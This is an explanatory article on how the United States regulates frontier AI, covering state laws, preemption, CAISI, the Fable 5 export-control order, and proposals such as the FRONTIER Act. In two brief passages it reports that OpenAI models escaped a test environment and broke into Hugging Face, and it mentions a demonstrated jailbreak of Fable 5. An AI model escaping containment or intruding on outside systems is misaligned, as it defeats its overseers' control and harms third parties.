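# A national AI regulator or state-by-state rules: the American debate and the state body proposed in California's SB 1047

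## Who makes AI rules in the United States

The United States has no dedicated regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general law on how companies build or sell AI systems, and most of the rules written for AI developers come from the states, especially California, where many of the largest developers have their headquarters. The debate over whether this should change combines the question of whether Washington or the states should write the rules with the question of whether a new agency is needed to apply them. In 2024, California came close to creating a state body to apply such rules through a bill known as SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Much of the debate has since moved to Congress.

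### States, Congress and the president

The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, which have general authority to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare. A state legislature therefore needs no permission to regulate AI. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, but "the absence of federal law cannot," as the law professor Rubenstein points out in *Federalism & Algorithms*.

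In 2024 alone, 41 states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI, according to a count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (2025). Most were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other sexual images of people without their consent, 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and 16 set up bodies to study how AI affects their government and society. Laws aimed at the developers of the most capable systems are much rarer. The main ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an act in Illinois. Even if Congress passes nothing, courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state business or burdens interstate trade too heavily.

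To create a federal regulator, Congress must pass a statute that establishes the office and lists its powers, then fund it through separate spending bills. An agency has only the powers Congress grants it, and a company that thinks an agency has exceeded them can sue.

A president can do a good deal without Congress, though mostly inside the executive branch. In October 2026 Donald Trump announced, without needing a vote in Congress, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). For private companies, by contrast, his executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review, in which developers give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's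 new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

An executive order can bind companies only by drawing on a power that Congress has already granted. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supplies for national defense, to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. A president also cannot cancel state laws by executive order. As Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) explains, only an act of Congress or a federal court ruling can do that.

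### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption comes from the Constitution's supremacy clause, which makes valid federal law override state law when the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. When it has not, courts sometimes infer preemption because a company cannot obey both laws, because the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one, or because federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state law.

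To illustrate the choices open to Congress, suppose a state requires AI developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, and Congress then passes a law giving them 15 days.

- If the federal law is a floor, 15 days is the national minimum and states may demand more. A developer covered by the state's law still has 72 hours to report there.
- If the federal law is a ceiling, states may not demand more. The 72-hour rule falls, and developers have 15 days everywhere.
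- If Congress has left the matter open, a court has to decide. A developer that reports on the second day satisfies both laws, so the state can argue that they do not conflict. The developer can answer that Congress chose 15 days on purpose, to allow time for a proper investigation.
- If Congress passes a moratorium with no rule of its own, the state cannot enforce its 72 hours and no federal deadline replaces it. Nobody owes a report.

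In a state that never had a reporting law, the deadline is 15 days under either a federal floor or a federal ceiling. The difference matters only where a state wants to go further. A ceiling can also be stricter than the state rule it replaces, as it would be if Congress set it at 24 hours. A Senate draft of September 2026 takes roughly this approach. It would override state AI laws but also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

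Congress has also preempted state law only in part. When it standardized nutrition labels, it let states enforce the federal rules but not change them. When it took over vehicle emissions in 1967, it allowed California alone to seek a waiver for its own standards. A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has typically supplied a federal rule when it displaced state ones. They also cite a Supreme Court holding that a federal scheme preempting state law must regulate the private parties involved, not simply forbid states to legislate in a field.

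### What a regulator does

A law can impose duties without creating a regulator. For example, a legislature can require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, set a fine, and leave the attorney general to sue those that don't. But someone must still decide which incidents are serious, whether near misses count, what a report must contain, and who reads it. Without a regulator, companies make these decisions first, and judges review them later in individual lawsuits.

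A regulator is a public body with permanent staff and legal powers to settle such questions in advance. Its main tool is rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft regulation, takes public comments, and issues a final version that binds companies much as a statute does, as long as the rule stays within the powers the legislature granted. The agency can revise the rule later without waiting for a new act. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because a definition written this year may not fit next year's systems well.

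Regulators also gather information and act on it before harm occurs, but their powers differ widely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, but a carmaker does not need its approval for each new model. A drug company does need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which employs thousands of scientists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, writes the rules for running them and keeps two inspectors on site at power plants. Most regulators can also impose penalties or ask a court for them. So a proposal to "create an AI regulator" might mean anything from an office that reads reports to one whose permission a company needs before it releases a product.

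### Who does what now

The nearest thing to a federal AI agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On September 29, 2026, the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October, presumably as a result, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

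CAISI tests AI systems and helps write standards. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page covers guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It lists no power to compel, license or fine developers. The center's access to unreleased models depends on agreements like those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. The center also assesses foreign systems, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Although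 this process resembles rulemaking, the final guide will be advice that developers can legally ignore.

The center also lacks a statute of its own, so its position depends on whoever runs the executive branch. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said that the center had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the report feared that politics would influence the center's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to transfer three of the center's senior officials. The White House had also not released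 its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, finalized in August, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. A House bill would make the center more secure by writing it into law, under yet another name that keeps the initials CAISI. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

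Binding federal rules apply to AI through agencies that regulate particular products or conduct. The FDA reviews medical devices that contain AI, the highway safety agency can order the recall of a self-driving car, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers about its chatbot. Lawyers call this a sectoral approach. It covers many uses of AI reasonably well, and a bipartisan House task force recommended it in December 2024. It gives agencies less power over a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use. In a 2025 report that Rubenstein quotes, the Congressional Research Service found no federal law "establishing broad regulatory authorities" over the development or use of AI.

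State attorneys general enforce most state AI laws. In Texas, for example, the attorney general can seek $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have corrected, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and daily fines if the violation continues. But their offices also enforce many other laws, including those against consumer fraud, and they usually act on AI after a complaint or an accident.

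### Frontier models

Much of the dispute concerns a handful of companies. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, lawmakers usually set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The common threshold is 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order used that figure for its reporting requirement, and SB 1047 adopted it the following year.

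A standard estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model multiplies its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. A chip performing a quadrillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work. Ten thousand such chips in parallel would need about four months, which puts training on this scale beyond most universities and start-ups.

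The count of training operations is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a threshold fixed in a statute gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Some laws therefore add a second test, such as the cost of training or the developer's revenue, and some proposals would let a regulator change the threshold.

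### From SB 1047 to the 2026 midterms

- February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California.
- August 2024: The California legislature passed an amended SB 1047.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and told agencies to promote the technology with minimal regulation.
- July 2025: The US Senate defeated a moratorium on state AI laws.
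- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.
- December 2025: Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act.
- March 2026: The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that it considers restrictive, without creating a new rulemaking body.
- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, which also requires audits of frontier developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
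- July 2026: The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of frontier developers, was before Congress, as Restrepo set out in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).
- September 2026: Senate negotiators' draft came to light, and leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House's request.
- November 2026: Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, a result that Smith examined in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

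The debate now has three sides. Supporters of a single national regulator want Congress to give binding powers over frontier developers to a new agency or an existing office. Defenders of state rules want state legislatures to keep the authority they have been using, with or without federal minimum standards. A third camp, which includes the Trump White House, wants national rules that preempt state rules, with no new body to write or enforce them. SB 1047 does not fit neatly into any of these positions, because it would have created a new regulator within a single state.

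## The case for a single national regulator

People who want a national AI regulator mostly object to states setting the rules for frontier developers, and rarely to what California, New York and Illinois ask of those developers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, argues that "the most important frontier safety challenges will be national—and often international—in scope." Supporters back this up with arguments about the market for AI models, national security, scarce expertise and the writing of detailed rules. Some of these arguments support a national regulator, but others support only a single set of rules.

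### One model for fifty states

The argument from the market runs as follows:

1. A developer trains a model once and offers the same model in every state.
2. If one state regulates how developers train and test models, its rule shapes the model that people in every other state use.
3. Those people have no vote in the state that wrote the rule.
4. So Congress, which the whole country elects, should write the rules for training and testing.

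Training a frontier model costs too much for a developer to make one version for California and another for Nevada. The argument for a single regulator is weaker for rules about how models are used. A company can add parental controls to a chatbot in one state without retraining the model, and OpenAI's blueprint would leave youth protection to the states. It also matters less that Nevadans can't vote for California's lawmakers while the states agree with each other. OpenAI describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing common requirements, so a Nevadan gets much the same protection whichever of the three a developer follows. Even if the whole argument is right, it only shows that Congress should write the rules. The Justice Department and the courts could enforce them without a new agency.

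### National security

A frontier model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Testers need knowledge from weapons programs, much of it secret, to judge how much help the model gives. Responding to their findings may require export controls or an agreement with an ally. Only the federal government holds the secrets, controls exports and conducts diplomacy, so supporters conclude that it, rather than the states, should assess and regulate these models. OpenAI says no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and cyber defense, or secure computing, and a state would struggle to replicate them too.

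This is a good argument for federal testing, but it gives little reason to stop states from regulating, because a state could require developers to submit to a federal test and publish the result.

The case for a single national regulator also leaves open which federal office should do the work. In June 2026 the White House put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of evaluating risks from advanced models. In a blueprint published the same week, OpenAI proposed giving the job to the civilian scientists at CAISI. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) describes the difference. An intelligence agency has access to secret information but publishes little of what it finds, which is a problem for anyone who wants a regulator because it would answer to the public.

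### Bullock's capacity argument

Supporters of a single national regulator want to pool AI testing expertise in Washington. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI companies want to hire them too. If fifty states compete for these people, most states will get none. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts only about five frontier labs, so one well-staffed national team could examine them all.

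Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, has built a fuller argument around this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reasons in five steps:

1. AI may turn out to have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do the regulating. It has far more capacity and expertise than any state, and it is the only body that the country can realistically entrust with complex, high-stakes security work.
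4. Nobody can build the necessary skill and institutions in days or even months.
5. So the federal government should start building them now.

The argument for a national regulator is like the argument for insurance, so it does not depend on AI being dangerous now or likely to become so. The country may pay for an office it turns out not to need, but without one, officials would have to improvise if the danger came.

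The argument depends mostly on step 3. Bullock puts the federal advantage at "orders of magnitude", which is plausible for the government as a whole, but CAISI, the obvious home for the work, is tiny. A single national team also has no backup if the White House loses interest in it, whereas if one state loses interest, the other states' laws stay in place. Bullock concedes a version of this problem, since his plan relies on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Bullock replies that a good statute would still be worth having because officials could use its powers once they took the risks seriously.

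The five steps also contain nothing about preemption, so the federal government could build its capacity while the states kept their laws. Bullock thinks that Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act has the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but that Congress should reject the June draft because it would displace too much state law.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Bullock's best example of what a regulator adds comes from Illinois. The state's frontier law requires developers to undergo independent audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," by auditors of "demonstrated competence," but it does not define those standards or that competence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor can expect to lose clients to more lenient ones. Bullock therefore predicts a race to the bottom in audit quality, slowed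 only by the fear of a lawsuit after a disaster.

A body with rulemaking power could address much of this by licensing auditors, revoking the licenses of lax ones, making them disclose who funds them, and specifying what an audit must cover. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to do any of this, so until the legislature amends it, the audits will depend on those two vague phrases.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but nobody can set a minimum quality for them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", while its competitors publish much more. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department prescribe the frameworks' form and minimum quality.

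The general argument is that someone must fill in a statute's details and keep revising them. Federal departments have done this for decades and no state agency has comparable experience, so the job should go to a federal agency.

This is a weaker argument against states than it seems. Illinois could pass an amendment giving one of its agencies the missing power. New York's RAISE Act already gives some rulemaking authority to the state's Department of Financial Services. Bullock answers that practical and constitutional limits "may" stop a New York financial regulator from supervising California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. That worry is fair but untested. By September 2026 the California legislature had also passed AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors and set requirements for their independence, so at least one state was working on the defect Bullock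 found in Illinois. The federal experience is also in the Commerce Department's older bureaus, while CAISI itself has produced only voluntary guidance.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how the federal government regulates a frontier model without a statute that sets out how. Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, had announced a model called Mythos in April, with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. It had since released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, to the public. On June 12 the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the country and including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably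 sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as the law professor Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about why. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness." Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's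 GPT-5.5, could also find. The company argued that no frontier developer could release anything new if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

There was no agreed test or threshold to settle the matter. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without the public comment a regulation would need. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein, this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

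Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order fit poorly with the export rules. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as exporting it, because users send prompts and get answers but never receive the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce's most likely reply is that a foreign rival could copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, a process known as distillation. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23 to challenge the order.

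The dispute ended without a court ruling. On June 26 Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them.

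Supporters of a national regulator see this episode as a result of having no statutory process. Bullock argues that even if the order was justified, the government was caught by surprise, had to stretch a power meant for other things, and gave the company no due process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that a privately negotiated settlement leaves the next company without guidance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* grants that the country may need licensing but concludes that "this is no way to do it." Anthropic took much the same position while complying with the order. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

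Whether a statute would have helped depends on its design. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have tested Fable before its release but could not have ordered it off the market afterward. Anthropic (2026) offered several designs in its Advanced AI Framework, which came out the same month. Under the most restrained, an agency could act only on listed grounds, such as an independent evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and would have to sue for any remedy. If catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under that design, a judge would have weighed the jailbreak report that Commerce and Anthropic instead negotiated over in private. But Commerce could still send another export letter unless Congress made the new process the only one.

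An opponent of a national regulator can draw the opposite lesson from the order, which is that officials who would use an old power against a company they were quarreling with might use a new one the same way. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who had already barred Anthropic from the Pentagon, celebrated the order. A statute can require equal treatment and quick court review, as Anthropic's framework does, but it cannot determine which officials will enforce it.

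In July OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, responded with a bipartisan bill that his office said would give the federal government "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models."

### Who wants a regulator, and who wants one set of rules

Many people call for a "national framework," but they differ in what they mean by it and what they would settle for. Those who mainly want a regulator would accept one that worked alongside state laws, while those who mainly want uniformity would accept preemption without a regulator.

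Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create a new agency to license work on AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. By March 2025 OpenAI was instead proposing that developers voluntarily let the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, review their models in return for protection from state rules on frontier models. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff," Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

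OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint falls between these two positions. It would make CAISI testing mandatory before release for the most capable models, once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman urged lawmakers that week to fund testing at the Commerce Department and reject pre-release approvals, which were central to his 2023 proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the testing requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with their releases, since an understaffed center would run out of time.

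OpenAI has since changed its position again. In September, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and promised to support state bills until Congress acts. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls reverse federalism, the states converge on common rules and Congress then adopts them. In an interview before the November elections, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that OpenAI would soon propose mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems. Skeptics have reason to wait for the details. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that while OpenAI endorses state bills, its president helps fund a super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit) that is trying to preempt state AI laws.

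Anthropic is closer to Altman's position of 2023. Its framework would let a federal agency fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed its violations and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The company presents these powers as options for lawmakers and suggests that they could start with something lighter. It opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as rigorous as the strongest measures it proposes, and even then would limit preemption to the functions that Congress takes over. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the ideas would renew accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework partly addresses this concern by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue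 or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Small rivals would be exempt, although the next company to meet the thresholds would face costs that the leaders had already absorbed.

Outside the industry, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a regulator. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government itself check developers' safety claims until a private market of approved assessors matures, and keep the authority to act when those assessors fail. Under this proposal, a federal law that did not meet the paper's conditions would not preempt any state law on frontier AI.

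The campaign against SB 1047 in August 2024 was more about uniformity and delay than about creating a national regulator. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), arguing that the bill would duplicate federal efforts and might begin a patchwork of state rules. It accepted that government had some role in regulating AI but proposed no new body. Five months later, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and with it much of what SB 1047 might have duplicated.

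California Democrats in the House also opposed the bill in letters dated August 15 and 19. In the first, eight members, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it. They argued in part that NIST was still working out how to evaluate AI models, so the state would be holding developers to standards that did not yet exist. This was a reason to wait for the federal government, but not a call for a federal regulator, since NIST only gives advice.

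Some who want clear federal law propose something much weaker than a licensing agency. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) recommends that Congress write the voluntary review in Trump's June order into statute, so that a later president cannot easily reverse it.

Obernolte and Trahan held opposing views before they agreed on a joint draft. He had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. She had long favored stronger oversight, and wrote that the cyber abilities of Mythos persuaded her to back the draft. To compromise, he accepted a federal body with rulemaking power and she accepted broad preemption. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,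 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him promoting it as a way to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road." Franklin stressed that it would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape."

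## How a federal AI regulator would be built

The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator inside the Commerce Department and leave most of the inspecting to private firms, but Congress could choose differently on both points. The regulator's place in the government largely determines who controls it. How much a developer must show before training, releasing or continuing to run a model depends on what the regulator can forbid.

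### Where the regulator would sit

An independent commission has several members instead of a single head. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each have five members, who serve staggered fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. Staff examine what companies file and recommend an action, and the members vote on it. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, outlined a version for AI. Companies building advanced general-purpose models would have had to register with an independent oversight body that could license and audit them.

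The attraction of a commission is its independence from the president. For decades a president could not fire commissioners just because of how they voted. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended this kind of protection, so a new AI commission would be much less independent than the one Hawley and Blumenthal had in mind. It would still have to take recorded votes, and dissenting members could publish their reasons. Commissions also become unable to act when too many seats stay empty.

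An office inside an existing department is quicker to set up because it can use the department's lawyers, budget and legal powers. Companies report to the office, and its head or a cabinet secretary decides what to do. Most of the federal bills propose this kind of office, but they name different departments. Commerce has CAISI, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* counts the center's existing work with developers among the "building blocks" of a federal system. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, for a later bill. Ted Lieu's bill on rogue AI would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. An earlier Senate bill, S. 5616, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office that would have overseen frontier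 models, chips and cloud computing services.

An office like this fails when the department's head has other priorities. The commerce secretary is supposed to help American companies sell abroad, and under the FRONTIER Act would also decide whether to suspend one of their best-selling products. The bill would create an under secretary for AI security to run the system day to day, but only the secretary could issue an emergency order. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary first but would not have to follow the advice.

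Congress could also divide the work among existing agencies. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes one example, Trump's June 2026 order, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, NIST and two White House offices to set up, by August 1, a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". This approach draws on expertise that no single office has. But the agencies can use only the powers they already hold, and Defense One (2026) reported that the order forbids them to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products. If testers found something alarming and the developer refused to cooperate, the government would again have to look for an old statute it could stretch to cover the case,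 as it did with Fable 5. With six offices involved, each could also reasonably expect another to act first.

### What the regulator could forbid

Before a company can sell a new drug, FDA scientists review its trial results and the agency must approve the drug. A standard review takes about ten months. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would submit the model itself along with its own test results, and government testers would try to get the model to provide dangerous help.

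An important design choice is whether a model can be released if the testers run out of time. A new drug stays off the market until regulators approve it. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, by contrast, a model can be released once the deadline passes. Suppose that five developers each release four frontier models a year and that one government team needs 30 days to test each model. The team could test 12 of the 20, and the other eight would be released untested unless the government hired a second team. If the law instead made developers wait, the same shortage would delay eight models, and the companies would blame the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology says that when the evaluator cannot block a release, much of the pressure on developers has to come from their liability for severe harm, which it calls the hardest part of OpenAI's plan to define.

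A check at release also misses anything a model does inside the company. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, borrows part of the approach used for drugs. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that stayed out could not deploy its model. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that tested badly.

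Licensing, the nuclear model, regulates the company. An applicant shows that it has competent staff, secure buildings and sound procedures, and the regulator grants a license that it can later suspend or revoke. This suits AI in one respect, since a licensed developer would be accountable for training and internal use as well as for products. But revoking a license would cut off all of the company's customers at once, so a regulator would hesitate to do it over anything short of disaster. Established developers could also afford the application more easily than newcomers could. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, and OpenAI has since dropped the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found the same pattern in the states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that passed mostly wrote existing industry practice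 into law.

Financial regulation relies on supervised private auditors. A listed company hires an accounting firm to check its books, and the firm gives an opinion that investors can read. The government seldom examines the books itself, but it decides which firms may do so. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had approved the company's accounts before it collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to register and inspect auditors.

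### Private verifiers or government examiners

The AI version of the supervised auditor is the independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body that assesses whether a developer controls its risks adequately. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan introduced IVOs to the federal debate in detail, and the FRONTIER Act kept them.

Supporters like IVOs because their methods can change without a new law or regulation. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea. In *What They're Saying*, a collection from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, he argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than legislators can. He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in the same collection that verifiers let oversight evolve as fast as the technology.

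*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes starting with government examiners because no private market of assessors exists yet. The examiners would inspect developers and test their models. The regulator would set standards that could never fall below a level already reached, and the government alone would impose "every binding consequence."

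The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five labs to cover, government examiners could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. Having so few customers could also discourage private verifiers from writing critical reports. If five developers each hire one independent verification organization (IVO), a verifier that loses a client loses a fifth of the market. But an administration that disliked the work could leave government examiner posts empty, while a private IVO would still owe a report every six months.

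The FRONTIER Act tries to make the private version work through licensing:

- An applicant must submit a plan with its tests, its methods, its way of checking that developers fix problems, and its way of keeping up with new models.
- The under secretary can grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
- The IVO must disclose where its money comes from.
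- It loses the license if it strays materially from its plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to be inadequately controlled. It can escape the last of these by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out.

The last rule gives a verifier a self-interested reason to record bad news, but the bill weakens another incentive by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the job, since one missed flaw could bankrupt it. But the protection means that nearly all of the incentive to verify carefully comes from the threat of losing the license.

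A bigger problem is that the duty to hire an IVO doesn't begin until a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If no applicant qualifies, the duty never begins, and the bill doesn't provide for a government examiner instead.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. It adds duties as companies get bigger. It measures size by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, so the amounts below are three-year totals.

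| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone past 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | A safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular reports on internal use |
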